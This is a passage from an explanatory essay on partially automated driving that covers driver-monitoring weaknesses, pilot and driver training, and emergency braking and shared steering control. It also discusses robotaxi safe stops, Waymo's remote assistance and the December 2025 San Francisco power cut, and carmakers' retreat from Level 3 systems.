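Both crashes happened even though Ford's cars had a camera that tracked the driver's eyes. The NTSB found that a brief glance at the road reset the distraction alert's timer. Suppose the alert comes after five seconds of looking away. A driver who repeatedly looks at the screen for four seconds and then at the road for half a second will never trigger it, although her eyes are off the road almost 90% of the time. A better system would add up the time spent looking away over a longer period.

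The camera also could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. Regulators could require makers to fix both weaknesses. The NTSB noted that the test programmes of Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, and IIHS, the US insurers' institute, are already stricter than American rules.

Older driver-monitoring systems checked only for a hand on the steering wheel. An IIHS study published in 2024 followed 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings. About half came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but had not moved it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers soon learned to respond before a warning escalated, which is easy to do without paying more attention to the road. Bainbridge had noticed a similar problem in control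 rooms, where managers made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, and operators copied the numbers without taking them in.

Reminders change where people look, but it is less clear whether partial automation makes them look away in the first place. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on workload and glances as mixed. In one experiment, though, keeping drivers' eyes on the road did not always prevent a crash. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), several of them from Volvo, had people supervise very reliable automation on a test track for 30 minutes, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then the car in front changed lane and revealed a stationary car or a bag of rubbish, and the automation did not respond. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the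 object.

The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, but this did not prevent the crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers saw the object and expected the car to deal with it. A camera would have classed all 21 as attentive. With so few drivers, the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 39%, and being on a test track may lead people to think they are in no real danger. Still, the manoeuvre was much like the one in San Antonio.

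Driver monitoring can detect sleep and prolonged looking away, and it probably reduces both, but it cannot yet measure whether the driver expects to have to act. At Level 3, where the driver is allowed to watch a film for an hour, the camera can only confirm that she is awake.

### What training can repair

Practice can restore operators' skills if it covers the right ones. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train in a simulator where manual control was impractical. She also noted that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has imagined. Operators need to learn general ways of solving problems, because written procedures cannot cover every case.

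Pilots also need to practise responding to surprises. Casner and colleagues (2013) gave 18 airline pilots problems such as a stall in a 747 simulator. The pilots did well when the problems were presented as in their regular tests, but responded more slowly and much less consistently when the same problems came unexpectedly. A pilot can evidently pass a stall test every year and still be poorly prepared for an unexpected stall. Landman and colleagues (2018) found that pilots who trained with varied and unpredictable scenarios did better in a later surprise test than pilots who practised the same skills in a predictable order.

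There is some evidence that training can reduce complacency. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) let some people experience the automation's mistakes while learning to use it, and only warned others that it could be wrong. Those who had experienced the mistakes later checked the automation's advice more thoroughly, though some participants still followed a false diagnosis. This fits the test-track result, where explaining the system's limits did not stop drivers from trusting it.

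Bainbridge thought the most successful automation might need the most spending on training, because its operators would get the least practice at work. Airlines can provide this training because they employ their pilots and regularly send them back to the simulator. Private drivers have no such arrangement, and many will perform their first emergency takeover on a public road.

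## Designs that avoid an emergency handback

Since most private drivers will never practise an emergency takeover, designers can try to build cars that don't need one. The table compares five ways to do this.

| Design | Who acts when conditions change | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The driver drives, with the machine as backup | The driver, then the machine if a crash is close | The machine brakes too late, or for nothing |
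| Shared control through the steering wheel | Driver and machine together | They push in opposite directions, or the driver's mind wanders |
| Planned, early handbacks | The driver, after a minute or more of notice | Something unplanned happens first |
| A machine that always reaches a safe state | The machine | It stops somewhere dangerous |
| A remote adviser | The machine, with advice from a person elsewhere | The advice is late or wrong |

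### The driver drives and the machine steps in

Automatic emergency braking needs no handback because the driver stays in control and the machine is the backup. If a collision looks likely, the car sounds a warning, and if the driver doesn't react in time, it brakes hard.

An emergency braking system must be designed to brake early enough to help but not so early that it interferes with the driver. Suppose the car can brake at 8 m/s² and a driver needs 0.9 seconds to swerve two metres to the side. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 12 metres to stop and travels 12.5 metres during the swerve. By the time the system has to brake, the driver has almost no other way to avoid the obstacle, so braking hardly interferes with what she was going to do. At 100 km/h, the car needs 48 metres to stop but only 25 to swerve. A system that brakes at 48 metres will annoy drivers who were about to change lane,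 but if it waits until 25, the car will hit the obstacle at about 70 km/h. Emergency braking is therefore better at preventing crashes in town than on a motorway, where it may only make them less severe.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS (2017) compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without this design. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often than cars with neither a warning nor automatic braking, and cars with both did so 50% less often. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20% and 56%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting the machine act when the driver does not. Cicchino (2022) found that systems that detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter, but found no evidence of a benefit in the dark without street lighting.

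The machine can also brake for a shadow or a bridge, and the car behind may then run into it. European regulators nevertheless require automatic braking. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that it is fairly easy to establish that a crash is about to happen and that hard braking is the best response. Doing nothing at that point guarantees a bad outcome, so braking adds little risk.

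Young and Stanton would often have the machine do even less. More than a quarter of collisions are rear-end crashes, partly because drivers find it hard to judge how fast they are closing on the car ahead. Young and Stanton suggest having the car advise the driver and making brake lights easier to read. They acknowledge that drivers may offset the benefit of better information, for example by driving faster at night with a system that helps them see.

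### Forces on the steering wheel

In haptic shared control, the driver keeps steering while a motor pushes the wheel towards the software's planned path, so she can feel what the software would do. She can follow the push or resist it, and resisting does not switch the system off. If the car's cameras mistake an old lane marking at the roadworks for the current one, her hands are already on the wheel when she feels it pull towards the cones.

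The paper by de Winter and colleagues is based on debates they held in front of students over ten years. David Abbink defends shared control, Joost de Winter defends traded control, and Bastiaan Petermeijer looks for common ground. Abbink thinks that driver and car should share control while the law holds the driver responsible and expects her to intervene at any time. He cites a simulator experiment by Frank Flemisch and colleagues (2008), in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had left steering to the automation ran off the road. Abbink accepts traded control once the automation is reliable enough for the manufacturer to take responsibility.

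De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that shared control adds little the rest of the time. On a narrow road in one simulator study, drivers strayed from the lane centre by an average of 7.4 centimetres with shared control and 8.7 without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, which lengthens the braking distance by about 15%. The researchers could prevent this by weakening the forces at high speed. If the software starts to overtake while the driver is trying to stay in her lane, the two steer against each other. A driver who follows the planned path closely may feel no force and be unsure whether the system is on.

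De Winter's main numbers come from an experiment on emergency steering by Akshay Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020). The automation steered round a pedestrian, did nothing, or steered into oncoming traffic. With traded control, the researchers disconnected the steering wheel, so the driver could not override the automation, whether it steered correctly or not. De Winter assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into traffic in 1%. For every 1,000 emergencies, he expects 10 collisions with traded control, 55 with shared control that pushes strongly and 228 with shared control that pushes weakly. The automation would steer the wrong way in only 10 of those emergencies, so at least 45 of the 55 collisions and 218 of the 228 would happen when it steered correctly but the driver prevented it from succeeding.

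This is a good argument for letting the machine make an emergency swerve, provided it has correctly identified an emergency. The calculation leaves out false alarms, in which the car swerves although nothing is in the way. Ordinary driving is far more common than emergencies, so even rare false alarms could outweigh the machine's advantage. The calculation also doesn't settle who should steer for the rest of the journey.

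Petermeijer led a test-track study in which the software steered the car uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers with shared control had to push against the wheel to correct the path, but they kept the assistance and preferred this arrangement. Petermeijer doubts that a hand on the wheel guarantees attention, since after long use a driver may be physically engaged but thinking about something else. There is little evidence either way.

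They agree that the choice depends on the surroundings. Traded control is better in simple, structured surroundings, where the car can warn the driver early or bring itself to safety. Shared control is better in moderately complex surroundings, where the system's limits are hard to define and the driver may have to correct it at once. In the most complex surroundings, such as city centres with mixed traffic, they expect the driver to switch off even shared control. They present this as a hypothesis and ask for experiments that use the same software in both arrangements. They also expect traded control to spread to more complex surroundings as the technology improves. Driverless taxis now work in the kind of traffic they consider most complex.

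### Handing back early

In a planned handback, the driver still takes over, but at a calm moment. The car can alert her a couple of minutes before the end of the stretch where automated driving is permitted, wait while she sits up and looks around, and hand over the steering when she is ready. Airline crews do something similar on most flights when they switch off the autopilot at a point they have chosen during the approach. On Air France 447, the crew instead had to take over when sensors froze.

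Petermeijer argues that drivers often make mistakes when they have little time, but rarely when they have plenty. Few experiments have tested very long time budgets, but the measured times give a rough idea of how long drivers need. The slowest unhurried driver in the simulator study by Eriksson, Banks and Stanton took just under 26 seconds to resume control, and drivers in Leeds needed up to 40 seconds to steady the car. These times add up to a little over a minute, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 2 kilometres.

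The car has to deal with whatever it meets over that whole distance, and if the driver is asleep, it needs somewhere to go at the end. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, made a similar point in a Reuters report that Carrier Management (2026) reprinted. He thinks a Level 3 car must be able to keep driving for at least six seconds after its warning, and probably much longer. He would prefer Level 4 cars that can operate in a wide enough range of conditions to be useful.

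A car that hands back control only at planned points is close to Level 4. Its driver is there to drive the parts of the journey outside its operating domain. If the car cannot handle a load falling from a lorry or a patch of fog without her, it still needs an emergency handback. The design suits city streets poorly, because nobody can predict how much warning there will be of the next problem.

### Why a stop is not always safe

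A machine that handles its own failures can operate without a driver, and the crash record of Waymo's taxis suggests that this works on city streets. The design depends on reaching a safe state, which for a car usually means stopping. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops, what traffic is behind it and who else needs the road.

An automated car that stops in its lane when it can't continue creates a hazard for the traffic behind it. In the BlueCruise crash in San Antonio, the Ford hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane. On a motorway, a driver who approaches a stopped car at 110 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 112 metres to stop. She can see hazard lights from much further away, but she also has to realise that the car is stationary. Some of the vehicles behind may have speed control that does not respond to stationary objects.

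An automated car can also stop in a dangerous place. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a Bosnian news report based partly on local television, describes a Waymo taxi that stopped on railway tracks in San Diego as the barriers came down. Its two passengers got out, and the empty car then reversed through a barrier, breaking its rear window. Nobody was hurt, and the city's transit operator is investigating why the car stopped there.

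Even a car that stops sensibly may need to be moved. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes taxis that sat in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out and then blocked traffic for hours. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) reports that a police officer at the scene of a shooting in Austin got into a Waymo and drove it out of the way.

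In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants J3016 to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He would arguably classify a car as Level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not, because it has not completed the fallback by itself.

The machine can also fail to stop when it should. In November 2026, California barred driverless Waymo cars from its freeways. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that regulators cited closed lanes, construction zones and a car that tried to pass a rolling road block, in which police vehicles weave across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. Having a safe place to stop did not help that car, because it did not recognise that it had to stay back. Waymo suspended its freeway trips nationwide and recalled its software to correct how the cars handle closed freeway lanes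 and junctions where police direct traffic. In 2014, Cummings had given a police officer waving cars through a red light as an example of a hard case.

### Comparing a takeover with a stop

To choose between a handback and an automatic stop, a designer has to know how often each goes wrong and how much harm follows. If an *exit* is any moment when the automation reaches its limit, the expected harm per hour of driving is

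exits per hour × chance that an exit leads to a crash × harm per crash

For a handback, the middle term is the chance that the takeover fails, which here means that it ends in a crash. For a stop, it is the chance that the stop causes a crash. **The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measurements.** One unit of harm equals the harm from an average injury crash.

| Response at the limit | Exits per hour | Chance of a crash | Harm per crash | Harm per 10,000 hours |
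|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent handback on a motorway | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Stop in a live motorway lane | 0.1 | 1 in 200 | 8 | 40 |
| Stop on the hard shoulder | 0.1 | 1 in 5,000 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Stop at the kerb of a city street | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On these numbers, stopping in a live lane is eight times as harmful as the handback, while stopping on the hard shoulder is about a third as harmful. A real car will sometimes reach the shoulder and sometimes not. If a share x of its stops end in a live lane, the two designs are equal when

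40x + 1.6(1 − x) = 5

which gives x ≈ 0.09. The car would have to reach the shoulder in at least 91% of its stops to do better than the handback.

The number of exits makes no difference as long as it is the same for both designs. But engineers who cannot count on a driver have to make the car handle more by itself. If that car reached its limits half as often as one that hands back control, it could stop in a live lane about 22% of the time and cause about the same harm. The result also depends heavily on how safely drivers take over. If one takeover in 100 ended in a crash instead of one in 1,000, the handback's harm would rise from 5 to 50, and even a stop in a live lane would be slightly less harmful.

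The formula treats exits as separate events and counts only the harm from crashes. It doesn't account for an ambulance stuck behind a stopped taxi, or for a single event that stops hundreds of taxis at once.

### Advice from a remote worker

Waymo's cars can get help from a person without giving up control, which Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares to phoning a friend. When a car meets an ambiguous scene, it sends a question to a remote worker, who replies or suggests a path round an obstacle. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment and uses or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

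Waymo gave more detail in a letter of 17 February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published. Agents answer individual requests from the cars, usually within seconds, rather than watching the cars for trouble. The car resolves the vast majority of its questions itself before an answer arrives. If it loses the connection, it can keep driving until it finds somewhere to pull over. If a car stops beside a motorway shoulder, specially trained staff can use a tool to move it off the road at 2 miles an hour, but as of the letter they had never done so outside training.

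Remote advice avoids much of what makes a handback hard. The agent has not spent an hour supervising a reliable machine and doesn't need to steady a moving car, but she has to understand an unfamiliar scene from camera images in a few seconds. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds one way between a car and an American centre, and about 250 to the Philippines, where about half of the agents work. A car at 25 miles an hour moves less than 3 metres in a quarter of a second, but 56 metres in the five seconds that an answer might take. Remote advice is therefore too slow for avoiding a collision, and Waymo does not use it for that.

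Other companies give remote staff more control. Tesla told the senator that, as a last resort, its operators may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Remote driving can clear a blocked lane, but the operator depends on the connection in a way that an adviser does not.

Remote advice can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had its signals on. According to the NTSB, the agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles in all passed the stopped bus, including some driven by people, and nobody crashed.

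*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, uses this case to question the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also raises the question of whether the agent held an American driving licence, but the agent was in Michigan, so the lack of one is unlikely to explain what happened. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it asked because it could not work out the answer itself.

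All seven companies that the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. This is a good point, and Waymo's crash record already measures that combination on ordinary days, though it is much weaker evidence of how safe the combination would be on a day when every car needs help.

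### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark and, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), mobile networks failed too. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in their requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. The company suspended the service, had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

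SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 *stoppages*, which is more plausible, because 1,500 cars would have been about half of Waymo's fleet across all its cities two months later. Some cars probably stalled several times.

People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews moved at least two of the cars. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City officials also complained that Waymo was slow to respond to them, in one case taking almost an hour.

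Such a queue can build up quickly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Suppose that 300 cars send a question in the same minute, half of the agents are free and each answer takes 30 seconds. The agents can then answer 70 questions a minute, and the last car waits more than four minutes for its answer. Meanwhile, it may be blocking other Waymo cars that are also waiting for answers. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures from that day, and suggests that staff may have to free particular cars first.

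Before Waymo explained what had happened, Smith had considered three possible causes: the cars had lost their connection, they had rejected the agents' advice, or the company had managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's explanation best fits the last of these. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The two are not entirely separate, since the software generated the requests. Waymo had written its confirmation rule for a small fleet and had not yet adapted it to a large one.

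In the power cut, one cause disabled many backups at once. On an ordinary day, a few cars in different places need advice at different times, and a small team can handle them. The power cut made many cars need advice at the same time, slowed the people who were supposed to help, and jammed the streets that recovery crews needed. An earthquake could do the same on a larger scale.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue of requests to remote agents, though agents will catch fewer of the cars' mistakes. The company told the city that it had improved training and now sorts problems by priority, but it would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it has for its fleet. Cummings argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over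 Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode shows regulators should control how companies use remote assistance.

### Waiting for full automation

Young and Stanton propose keeping a task under full human control until a machine can do all of it with perfect reliability, then automating it completely, which would remove the handback. Human involvement usually falls in steps as the technology improves. They call their proposal the "cliff-edge" principle because, on a graph of human involvement against the level of automation, the line stays level and then drops straight to zero. They expect full automation of driving to take several decades.

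Don Norman argued in 1990 that problems arise from automation with intermediate intelligence, which can handle many situations but not all of them. Automation also tends to help most in easy conditions, when people need it least, and to leave the hard conditions to them.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation (2017) give the main reply, that waiting leads to more deaths. They modelled what would happen if regulators allowed automated cars only 10% safer than human drivers, and compared this with waiting for much safer cars. For example, in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, if automated cars did half of the driving and were 10% safer, about 2,000 fewer people would die each year. Waiting twenty years would therefore mean about 40,000 more deaths.

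But whether that figure is a gain or a loss depends on the drivers as well as the cars. If drivers handled takeovers so badly that the same cars were 5% more dangerous overall, 1,000 more people would die each year. The laboratory evidence on handbacks gives some support to Young and Stanton's doubts about such estimates.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. RAND argues for *imperfect* automation, as long as it is safer than people, while Young and Stanton's best evidence is against *partial* automation, which relies on a person to make up for the imperfections. A driverless taxi in a mapped city is imperfect but has no driver to hand back to, so it can satisfy most of both arguments. In the meantime, emergency braking saves lives and leaves the driver in control. The arguments conflict most over Level 2 and Level 3 cars, and nobody has a reliable figure for those cars' net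 effect on deaths.

### What carmakers have chosen

Several carmakers have stepped back from Level 3, mainly for commercial reasons. BMW is dropping Personal Pilot from the revised 7 Series. Its development chief, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was still too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would pursue it if a viable business model emerged. S&P Global (2026) says that the systems' limited use and regular deactivation disappointed customers, and puts their price at €6,000 to €7,000. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), BMW was likely to charge about €1,450 for the Level 2 system that replaces Personal Pilot.

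Mercedes-Benz made a similar decision about Drive Pilot because demand was low, according to the Reuters report. The system's limited speed, restricted conditions and small area of use had held demand down. A spokesperson said Mercedes plans to release an improved Level 3 system in a few years. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its own system in 2025 because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about demand. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, people in the industry estimated that developing a Level 3 motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as a Level 2 system for city streets.

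These commercial reasons stem partly from the handback problem, since a driver who has to put her book down whenever the traffic speeds up gains little free time. A manufacturer that tells drivers they may look away is also more likely to have to pay for a crash.

ABI Research describes the systems replacing Level 3 at BMW and Mercedes as "Level 2++", meaning they can steer for a whole journey while the driver watches the road. They don't depend on a Level 3 transition demand, but they again require drivers to supervise for long periods, now on more kinds of road, and people do this badly.

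Ford and General Motors, by contrast, plan to introduce eyes-off driving in 2028. Ford plans to offer it on affordable electric models, and its executive Doug Field said the aim was to save customers time at low cost. GM plans to start with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large electric vehicle, according to another S&P Global report. Honda has also announced plans. These systems may sell better than Drive Pilot did if cheaper sensors and wider operating conditions make them more useful, but the companies will still have to show that drivers can take over or that the cars can stop safely without the driver's help.

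In December 2025, China's government approved its first Level 3 cars, a Changan saloon for congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and an Arcfox for designated roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. BMW and Mercedes had trouble selling systems with similar limits.
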